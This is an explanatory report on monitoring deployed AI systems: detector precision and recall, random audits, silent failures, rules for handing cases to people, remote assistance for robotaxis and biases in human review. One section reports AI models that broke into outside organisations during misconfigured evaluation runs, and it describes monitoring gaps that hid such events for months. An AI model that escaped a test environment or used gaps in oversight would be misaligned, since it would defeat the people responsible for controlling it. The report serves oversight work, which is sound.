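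A second filter can remove false flags before anyone reads them. Anthropic uses one when it monitors how its staff use AI agents. Language models review the agents' work, and researchers read roughly 50 records a week. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary of the company's results, the commentator thezvi (2026) calls the first stage mostly excellent. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

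A filter that strict would reduce the invented judge's 4,950 false flags to about 27. If it also threw away half of the 800 true flags, precision would rise to 94%, but recall would drop to 40%, leaving 600 badly served customers off the reviewers' list.

### Checking a detector against human labels

The unit should measure a judge's recall and its rate of wrong flags separately, on cases that people have labelled without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's overall rate of agreement with human reviewers is badly misleading when failures are rare. At the invented service, a judge that passed every case would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but find no failures, while the judge with 80% recall would agree only 94.85% of the time.

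With those two figures, the unit can also estimate the true failure rate from the share of cases the judge flags, which is q in this formula:

true failure rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

The invented judge flags 5.75% of cases, so the estimated failure rate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But a half-point error in measuring the judge can change the estimate threefold. If the judge really flags 5.5% of good cases instead of 5%, the same 5.75% of flags implies a failure rate of about 0.3%. A unit that wants to know how many cases go wrong can't rely on this correction alone.

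### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

The hypothetical judge leaves 94,250 cases a day unflagged, and 200 of them are failures. A real unit would not know how many failures the judge missed and would have to estimate the number by auditing a random sample of the unflagged cases.

About one in 471 unflagged cases is a failure, so an audit of 1,000 finds about two. If it finds two, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among unflagged cases is 0.024% to 0.72%. In a day's traffic, that means 23 to 680 missed failures and a recall of 54% to 97%, a range that rules out a very bad detector but is too wide to distinguish a mediocre one from an excellent one.

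About one such audit in eight would find no failures at all. That result would still be compatible with roughly 280 missed failures a day, because the 95% upper limit after zero findings in n cases is about 3/n. A report of "no failures found in the audit" without a confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty. One NIST attendee called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

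A larger audit narrows the estimates, but slowly. If the unit reads 10,000 cases and finds 21 failures, the estimated range is about 120 to 300 missed failures a day, and recall is between 73% and 87%. The unit can spread the audit over ten days at 1,000 cases a day, provided the system and its customers do not change much during that time. If failures become ten times rarer, an audit of 1,000 cases will find no failures four times out of five.

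The unit can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged cases scored just below the judge's threshold and contain 150 of the 200 failures. Reading 500 cases from that group and 500 from the rest lowers the standard error of the estimate from about 137 missed failures to about 107. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group that looks safe, which the unit must still sample.

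Reviewers' mistakes matter most in audits. If an audit of 1,000 cases includes about two real failures, a reviewer who wrongly fails one good case in 500 will add about two false ones, which doubles the estimate. A second person should confirm each failure the audit finds, and someone should recheck a few of the passes.

Customer complaints can also be used to estimate the judge's recall, which takes less work because it avoids reading unflagged cases. If customers complain about 100 real failures and the judge had already flagged 95 of them, the estimate is 95%. This is right only if the judge finds the failures customers complain about no more easily than the others. That is a strong assumption, since a failure that is obvious to a customer is probably easier for a judge to find too, and both may overlook the missing refund. Random audit is the only method that works without an assumption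 about which failures the detectors miss.

### Measurements that fail unnoticed

Detectors can also break, and a broken one may give the same readings as it would for a healthy system. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness. A measurement is blind to a type of failure if its readings during that failure look just like its normal readings and no other signal in use shows a difference. Such a failure can go undetected indefinitely unless someone adds a new measurement or reviews the outputs, or the harm becomes visible another way.

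One of Bajaj's examples comes from TRL, an open-source library for training language models. A one-line miscalculation corrupted the updates to the model, but the training loss, the usual sign of progress, went down as normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj also cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. No standard metric in that study detected more than two of the seven types of failure examined.

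Bajaj counted 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. Bajaj worked alone, and the person who checked the classifications also wrote the study of agents. At least one of the six classes of failure is silent by definition, which pushes the share up, but the collection cannot include silent failures that nobody has discovered yet.

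### Traffic that the detectors did not cover

A random audit covers only the cases on the list the unit samples from. If some traffic never gets onto that list, neither the detectors nor the audit will find problems in it.

Anthropic runs classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August 2026, and thezvi gives the same figures in his commentary on that report.

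The gap lasted eleven months partly because it left no trace where people looked. According to The Next Web, a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flags reached any review. To staff watching for flags, a platform without classifiers would have looked the same as one without misuse. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

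The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

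This is reassuring about the transcripts the model flagged. But the random sample came from flagged exercises, so it can't be used to estimate what the model missed among millions of other exchanges. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

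A unit can guard against such gaps by comparing the number of cases each detector has checked with the number the system has handled. At the invented service, a judge that checked 96,000 of 100,000 cases left 4,000 unchecked, whatever its precision. The unit can also send a harmless test message through every route each day, containing a phrase that the detector should always flag. If no flag arrives, the detector is off or the flag has been lost.

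### Evidence that nobody read for three months

The break-ins at the three outside organisations happened during evaluation runs, in which Anthropic tests what its models can do. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models' actions took effect on real systems, although these were not live cases in the ordinary sense. The earliest break-in was in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

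The transcripts had therefore contained the evidence for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of transcripts. When it extended its monitoring earlier in the year, it also missed third-party evaluations, where the incidents occurred.

Random sampling works well for estimating how often common failures occur, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. If the company had sampled 10% of those runs at random, an illustrative figure, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. It would have had only about a 0.3% chance of including a run from all three incidents, because two of them consisted of a single run each. For failures this rare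 and serious, a detector has to check every case, and random audits can only test whether the detector works.

Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his earlier questions suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He was a critic demanding more disclosure, but the dates Anthropic published fit his argument, since the review started only after another company's announcement. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. He complained that the company had not fully answered.

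Anthropic accepts that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner. It has since built a classifier that checks runs in progress for unexpected internet access and for attempts to leave the test environment. When it flags an attempt, Anthropic says, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

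## How a live case is passed to a person

A detector that flags a case before the system settles it gives the organisation a chance to prevent harm. Anthropic's new classifier ends the task, but a support service can't end every doubtful conversation. It can instead block the reply or action, ask the customer another question, run the model a second time, fall back to a simple rule that engineers wrote in advance, hand the case to a person, or let the output pass and repair any damage later.

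### Time and reversibility

The choice depends mostly on how long the case can wait and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| Time before the output takes effect | Harm can be undone | Harm cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Too short for a person to answer | Let it pass and check afterwards, or use a simple rule | Block it, or fall back to a safe state |
| Long enough for a person | Ask again, and hand over if the likely saving exceeds the cost | Hold the action until a person decides |

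At the invented support service, software can check in milliseconds whether a refund order exists, so it can block a false promise of a refund without involving a person. If a customer asks to send money to a new bank account, the system should hold the payment until a person reviews it, because the company may never recover a wrong payment and an hour's delay rarely hurts an honest customer. If the system misstates a shop's opening hours, a later correction is usually enough.

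Blocking can also do harm. For driverless cars, the safe state is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Order to Adopt*, the new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, calls this a "minimal risk condition". A car that stops in the road may keep its passenger safe but hold up a fire engine.

### The handover rule

Suppose an error costs E and a handover costs H, which covers the employee's time and the customer's wait. The system errs on this case with probability p, and the person would err with probability q. If the system settles the case, the expected cost is pE. If the person settles it, the expected cost is H + qE. A handover is therefore cheaper when

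pE > H + qE, or (p − q)E > H

Dividing by E gives the threshold p > q + H/E. With the invented values E = $50, H = $5 and q = 0.03, the system should hand over the case when p is above 0.03 + 5/50 = 0.13.

The invented system handles 1% of its cases poorly, far below that threshold, so handing over an average case would cost 5 dollars and make an error more likely. The threshold falls as errors become more expensive, to 0.04 at E = 500, but it never drops below 0.03, where the person is no better than the system.

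The rule also helps to compare detectors as triggers for handovers, and one with higher recall can save less money. Suppose all the service's current flags, 30% of which are right, arrived before the reply went out. Each handover would save (0.30 − 0.03) × 50 − 5 = 8.50 dollars, or 17,000 dollars a day over 2,000 flags. The hypothetical judge with 80% recall finds more failures, but only 13.9% of its flags are right, so each handover would save 46 cents, or about 2,600 dollars a day in total.

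E depends on whether the unit finds and repairs the error. If the unit finds 60% of errors and repairs each for 20 dollars, and each error it misses costs 95 dollars, E is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 95 = 50 dollars. If it found 80% of errors, E would fall to 35 dollars and the handover threshold would rise to about 0.17. A company that is better at finding and repairing errors afterwards therefore needs to hand over fewer cases.

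### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea behind the handover rule comes from character recognition. C. K. Chow described it in publications from 1957 and 1970, both listed in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). Chow's machine could leave a character unnamed when the probability of its best answer was too low, which later researchers call the reject option. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the machine rejects when the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. The handover rule is the same, with c = q + H/E. At the invented service c is 0.13, so the system keeps a case only if the probability of its best answer is above 87%.

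*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so a confidence score can be rough as long as it puts cases on the correct side of each threshold.

Chow's rule doesn't depend on who receives the rejected case. Learning to defer uses past decisions to estimate where people are more likely to be right than the model, so q can vary by type of case. If support agents err on 2% of duplicate charges and 20% of customs questions, the thresholds are 0.12 and 0.30. The threshold is higher for customs questions because a handover helps less there.

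Those past decisions are hard to collect. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) says that existing methods require human predictions for every case in the training data. The paper's method, DeCCaF, needs only one expert's prediction per case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) adds that when an analyst declines a payment or a model blocks one, there is often no known outcome by which to judge the decision.

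### When people can take only a fixed number of cases

If 2,000 cases a day pass the threshold and staff can take 500, the service should rank them by expected saving, (p − q)E − H, and hand over the top 500. Ranking by p alone would put a case with a 40% chance of a 20-dollar error above one with a 20% chance of a 200-dollar error, even though handing over the first saves an expected 2.40 dollars and the second 29. If some cases take much longer than others, it is better to rank them by expected saving per minute of staff time.

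Limited capacity also changes who should take which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything. Learning to defer in its usual form would send her every case, although she should get only the hardest. Suppose she errs on 2% of all cases, and a colleague errs on 3% of easy ones and 20% of hard ones. If they split one easy case and one hard case, the expected number of errors is 0.05 when she takes the hard one and 0.22 when she takes the easy one.

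DeCCaF estimates each analyst's chance of error, then looks for the lowest-cost way to assign all the cases within each analyst's workload limit. Alves and colleagues, who work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested it on teams of nine simulated analysts. *FiFAR* (2023) compares similar methods in 300 scenarios, also with simulated experts, because large datasets of real human decisions are not available. Such tests can show whether the assignment method works, but not how real staff would perform at the end of a shift.

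### Bad estimates and missing context

Chow assumed the probabilities were known, but in practice a company has to estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues finding that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the invented service shortens its refund window, and the system still reports a 5% chance of error on refund questions when the true figure is 25%. The system keeps those cases, which cost an average of 6 dollars more each than handing them over.

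Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class of case, which would let the service be stricter on refunds than on deliveries. The thresholds need regular checks against audited cases. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) cites early experiments with drifting data in which a reject option with a fixed threshold did not significantly improve performance.

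The estimate of q can also be too low if the system passes along too little of the case. An agent who receives only the customer's last message has to guess the rest or ask for it again. If this raises q from 0.03 to 0.15, the saving on each case the service now flags falls from $8.50 to $2.50, before counting the agent's extra time.

### A customer-service handover

In the invented service, a customer writes that she has paid twice for the same order. The system finds two charges but can't determine whether she placed two orders. It estimates a 20% chance that it will make an error, which is high enough to pass the case to a person. The system should also pass on the case whenever a customer asks to speak to a person, whatever the estimated chance of error, because the customer may have information that the system lacks.

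The system first freezes the case so that it can't promise or pay anything while a human agent decides. It tells the customer that a person will take over, how long this should take, and that she can close the chat and get the answer by email.

It then sends the case to an agent who has permission to issue refunds. The agent gets the whole conversation, both payment records, a list of anything the system has already promised or done, and the reason for the handover. A summary written by the model saves reading time, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the handover, so the agent also needs the original records.

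The agent sees that there was only one order, issues the refund, checks that the payment system has accepted it, and writes to the customer. The AI system does not resume the conversation until the agent releases it. The agent also records the right answer and whether the handover was necessary, which helps the unit estimate p and q for similar cases.

The service needs a plan for when no agent is free. For example, if no agent opens the case within an hour, the service could give the customer a time for a call and move her up the queue. Without a time limit, a handover can become another silent failure, in which the system counts the case as passed on but nobody picks it up.

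### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car usually sends a person a single question and stays in control of the driving. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that California approved its rules for these cars on 28 April 2026. The rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. To run cars without a driver, a company must describe what triggers a request for help, how fast staff respond, what data they see, and the average and maximum transmission delay.

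Several companies described their arrangements in letters to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

According to Waymo's letter, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. Software matches the request with a free agent certified for that type of task. The agent may check whether the car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and resolves most requests itself before the agent answers. It checks any suggested path against current conditions and can reject it. The agent then returns to the pool, usually within seconds. A separate team in the United States deals with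 collisions and the police.

This design needs few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles.

Companies draw the line between advice and control in different places. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though the company says they have never done this outside training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

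All of the companies rely on the car to reject dangerous advice. This works best when the advice conflicts with something the car can detect. It works less well when the car asks a question it can't settle itself, because the employee's answer may then decide what the car does, even though the employee can't steer it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove past a school bus after an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

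Remote staff are also too slow to prevent a crash. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad, but a person then has to read the question and answer it. If that takes five seconds, a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 67 metres in the meantime. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance to the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that no research or federal standard has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. It also says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on people or how many staff would be enough.

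### Handovers that arrive in bursts

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests piled up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

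Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). The office of Dave Cortese, the state senator behind a new law on driverless cars, reported about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but it may have counted stoppages rather than cars, since one car can stop several times. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

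Queues like this grow quickly. If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, an illustrative figure, they can answer 210 a minute. If 300 requests arrive each minute, 2,700 are waiting after half an hour, and a car joining the queue then waits about 13 minutes.

The handover rule doesn't account for this if the company treats H as fixed. When a long wait raises H from 5 to 20 at the invented service, the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.43, and the system should keep many cases it would normally pass on. The formula also treats each case as separate. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

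Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the outage an "operational management failure". Waymo's account largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, it paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce requests. Similarly, when thousands of customers ask about the same event, a support service can have one person decide the answer and the system apply it to all of them.

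California has responded with a law, signed on 30 September 2026 and summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and must immediately tell local authorities where their cars are when a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency services. Communications capacity will not shorten the queue, though, unless the companies also have enough agents.

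### Putting it right for the person affected

Some errors get through whatever the threshold. The company should then contact the customer with the duplicate charge without waiting for her to complain. The notice should explain what went wrong, what the company has done about it, and how to reach a person if she disagrees.

Reversal means putting her back where she would have been, here by paying the refund. If the missing money also caused an overdraft fee, the company should compensate her for that too. A fixed payment to everyone affected is often fairer than bargaining case by case, which favours people who complain. Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers, which avoided tracing who had lost what but was of little use to anyone who had already cancelled.

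Reversing the system's action is not always the right remedy. If the system promised a refund that the policy does not allow, the customer may have spent money because of that promise. The company may have to honour it, since a tribunal held Air Canada liable in such a case. When the system has overpaid a customer by a few dollars, asking for the money back probably costs more than it recovers.

One confirmed failure should also prompt a search for earlier cases of the same kind. If refund orders had been missing for two weeks at the invented service, about 280 customers whose cases nobody flagged would still be waiting for their money. The unit can find them by running its missing-order rule over the stored records.

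The search should begin at the release that introduced the fault, which may be weeks before the first complaint. Reviewers need to check a sample of the matches, because some customers will have withdrawn their requests or received the money another way. They should also check some refund cases that did not match, in case the system phrased its promise in words the rule does not cover. The search can go back only as far as the records do, so the company should consider such searches when deciding how long to keep records.

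A company has more difficulty compensating people who aren't its customers. A bus passenger stuck behind a stalled robotaxi has no account to credit, and the company doesn't know who she is. Under the new California law, a court can impose civil penalties for certain violations, but the money goes to the city or county that brings the case.

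## How people review flagged cases

If the invented support service adopts the hypothetical judge, it will have 5,750 flags a day, of which only about one in seven will mark a real failure. People have to identify the real failures, as is common practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the investigating, although software does much of the detecting and alerting.

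### From flag to closed case

The customer with the duplicate charge received a message promising her a refund that nobody had ordered. The judge, which can read the payment record, flags her case. Software then ranks it by how likely the flag is to be right, how much a failure would harm her, and whether quick action would reduce that harm. Her case ranks above one involving a clumsy greeting because she may soon be overdrawn.

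Next, the software assigns the case to a reviewer who knows the refund policy and has not dealt with this customer before. Reviewers should not pick their own cases, since they would probably take the quick ones first. The reviewer reads the conversation, looks for a refund order, compares the reply with the written standard and records "good", "poor" or "cannot tell". Without the third option, the reviewer would record guesses as facts. If the case is expensive or doubtful, a second person judges it without seeing the first verdict.

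The company pays the customer as soon as the verdict is final, and the reviewer then records the likely cause. The reviewer can close the case once the customer has been paid and somebody has taken responsibility for the fault. The repair may take weeks, so it needs its own entry, linked to every case the fault affected. Without a separate entry, the case would stay open needlessly, or closing it would hide a fault that still exists.

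A good case record contains everything another reviewer needs to reach a verdict. It includes the whole conversation, the payment record as it stood at the time, the documents the system looked up and the actions it tried. It also identifies the detector that raised the flag and the versions of the model, its instructions and the refund policy in force at the time. If the policy has since changed, a reviewer who has only the new one may mark a correct reply as wrong. The reviewer adds the verdict, the evidence for it, the right answer, the cause and the remedy. When a second reviewer overturns a verdict, the unit should keep both, because it needs the first to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

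### Five causes that can look alike

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | At the invented service | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The system lacked a fact it needed | No document covers refunds on a new product | Staff who maintain the documents |
| Bad input data | The system received a wrong or late record | The payment feed showed one charge instead of two | Data engineers |
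| Wrong policy | The system followed a rule that is itself at fault | The written refund window is shorter than the law allows | The manager who owns the policy |
| Model error | The system had what it needed and still failed | It promised a refund and placed no order | The system's engineers |
| Impossible request | No reply could have given the customer what she wanted | She wants a refund for something another shop sold her | Nobody, if the system explained this clearly |

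Reviewers can rarely tell from the conversation alone what caused a bad answer. If the system quotes the wrong refund window, the right document may be missing, the search may have fetched a different one, or the model may have misread the right one. Naveed and colleagues add that errors in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that is working properly.

A reviewer or engineer can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and rerunning the case in a copy of the system that can't make payments. A single rerun proves little because the output varies between runs. If the system answers correctly in two of ten runs without a document and in nine of ten with it, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

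Wrong policy is the most awkward of the five, because the system did what the company told it to do. Reviewers can't rate the case "poor" without blaming the system, or "good" without hiding the customer's complaint. They should record that the system followed the policy and that the policy needs attention. If they mark every such case as a model error, engineers may retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

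### More flags than people can read

If a review takes four minutes, about 19 people working seven hours each can read 2,000 cases a day. The unit would need 55 reviewers to read all 5,750 daily flags. With 19, it would leave 3,750 flags unread each day, and after a week a flag joining the back of the queue would wait 13 days.

If the reviewers read 2,000 of the 5,750 flagged cases in random order, they see about 278 of the 800 failures that the judge flagged. The other 522 stay unread in the queue, and the judge missed another 200 of the day's 1,000 failures.

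Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 85% of the poorly handled cases they read, they confirm 237. If they also mark 5% of the 1,722 good cases as poor, they add 86 false verdicts, and about 27% of their "poor" verdicts are wrong. That share is so high because good cases outnumber poorly handled ones in the queue by six to one. The company may pay refunds it does not owe, and some of the wrong verdicts could end up in training data.

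Better ranking helps with both problems. In the table's second row, which uses an invented ranking, the 2,000 flags that people read include 640 of the 800 true ones.

| Order of the queue | Failures read | Failures confirmed | Good cases condemned | Share of "poor" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 278 | 237 | 86 | 27% |
| Well ranked | 640 | 544 | 68 | 11% |
| Perfectly ranked | 800 | 680 | 60 | 8% |

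The service currently flags 2,000 cases, of which 600 are real failures. The same reviewers would confirm 510 of these. Switching to the judge without ranking its flags would therefore cut confirmed failures by more than half, even though the judge flags more real failures.

As with handovers, the ranking should weigh how harmful a failure would be as well as how likely it is. The unit should also set aside perhaps 100 reviews a day for flags drawn at random from the bottom of the queue. If many of those are failures, the ranking is wrong.

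Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more work to review.

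Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them. A rule can confirm the 50 missing refund orders a day by comparing two records, and reviewers can check a sample of those instead of waiting for each to reach the top of the queue. Letting software discard flags is riskier. Anthropic's second filter for monitoring its staff's AI agents twice discarded most of the true positives, so moving doubtful flags down the queue is safer than deleting them. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

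### Why people miss rare failures

The 85% recognition rate is unlikely to stay fixed, because people miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

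Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true increase may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

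The effect also appears in real screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases were positive. A special session also differs from a working day in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

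All of this evidence comes from images. The effect may be larger or smaller for someone reading a support conversation, who can look up the payment record. The biggest risk for an oversight unit is probably in random audits of unflagged cases, where only one case in 471 at the invented service is a failure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If auditors recognised 40% of the failures in front of them, the unit would estimate that the judge misses 80 failures a day when it misses 200, and would put the judge's recall at 91% instead of 80%.

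Reviewers can also become too strict as failures become rarer. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they began to include milder examples in it. At the invented service, reviewers might start condemning slightly clumsy replies once serious failures became scarce, so the failure rate would appear not to fall. Telling people after each case whether they were right reverses the shift, but makes them too reluctant to report a failure.

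### Planted cases, recalibration and rotation

One remedy is for the oversight unit to add cases with known answers to the queue. Airports already do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot the weapon learn at once that it was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students looking for letters. In one experiment, planting targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, students looked for two different letters, and planting only one of them did not make students better at finding the other. So planting cases with missing refunds would probably not help reviewers notice a misquoted delivery date.

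The benefit is also less certain when planting competes with other uses of people's time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) used simulated images to compare planted targets with double screening at the same workload. Planting raised correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from images without them.

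If 100 of the invented unit's 2,000 daily reviews were planted cases, reviewers would see 264 real failures instead of 278. They would have to recognise about 89.5% of those failures, up from 85%, to confirm as many as before. Even without that improvement, planted cases may be worth the time because they let the unit measure each reviewer's errors.

Test cases with known answers can also be used to correct reviewers' answers afterwards. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images without a known answer. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the test images with known answers, and asked some participants for a probability instead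 of a yes or no. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when half the test images showed cancerous cells than when a fifth did.

In the groups whose test images were 20% cancerous, correcting the probabilities worked better than anything else the researchers tried. They used the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are chosen to fit the answers on the test images. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a probability of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and then corrected the average. The result missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% when people simply voted yes or no, and its false-alarm rate was only about 3%. The last step was essential, because correcting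 individuals alone had raised their misses to around 60%.

Fatigue and boredom need a different remedy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets, and found that they missed rare ones mainly because their minds wandered (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). This is a reason to rotate reviewers between tasks and keep sessions short, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured wandering attention rather than the effect of breaks.

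Rotation might also help by giving reviewers a period with more failures to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen searches.

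A more lasting approach is to mix unmarked audit cases into the flagged queue. With 200 audit cases and 1,800 flagged ones, reviewers at the hypothetical service would see a failure about once in every eight cases. Becker's results suggest that mixing them in will help less if the failures the judge missed don't resemble those it flagged.

### Deference to the machine

A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may just agree with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on over-reliance, distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing problems the machine did not point out). At the invented service, a reviewer might mark a good reply as bad because the judge did, or agree with the judge that a reply was too curt and not notice that the refund order was missing.

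People defer more to AI systems when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions attributed to an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

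People may also check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and were confident in its work but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A reviewer would make the same mistake on a refund case by reading the reply for tone and accuracy without opening the payment system. A short checklist for each type of case would address this. The refund checklist would start with "Is there a refund order?"

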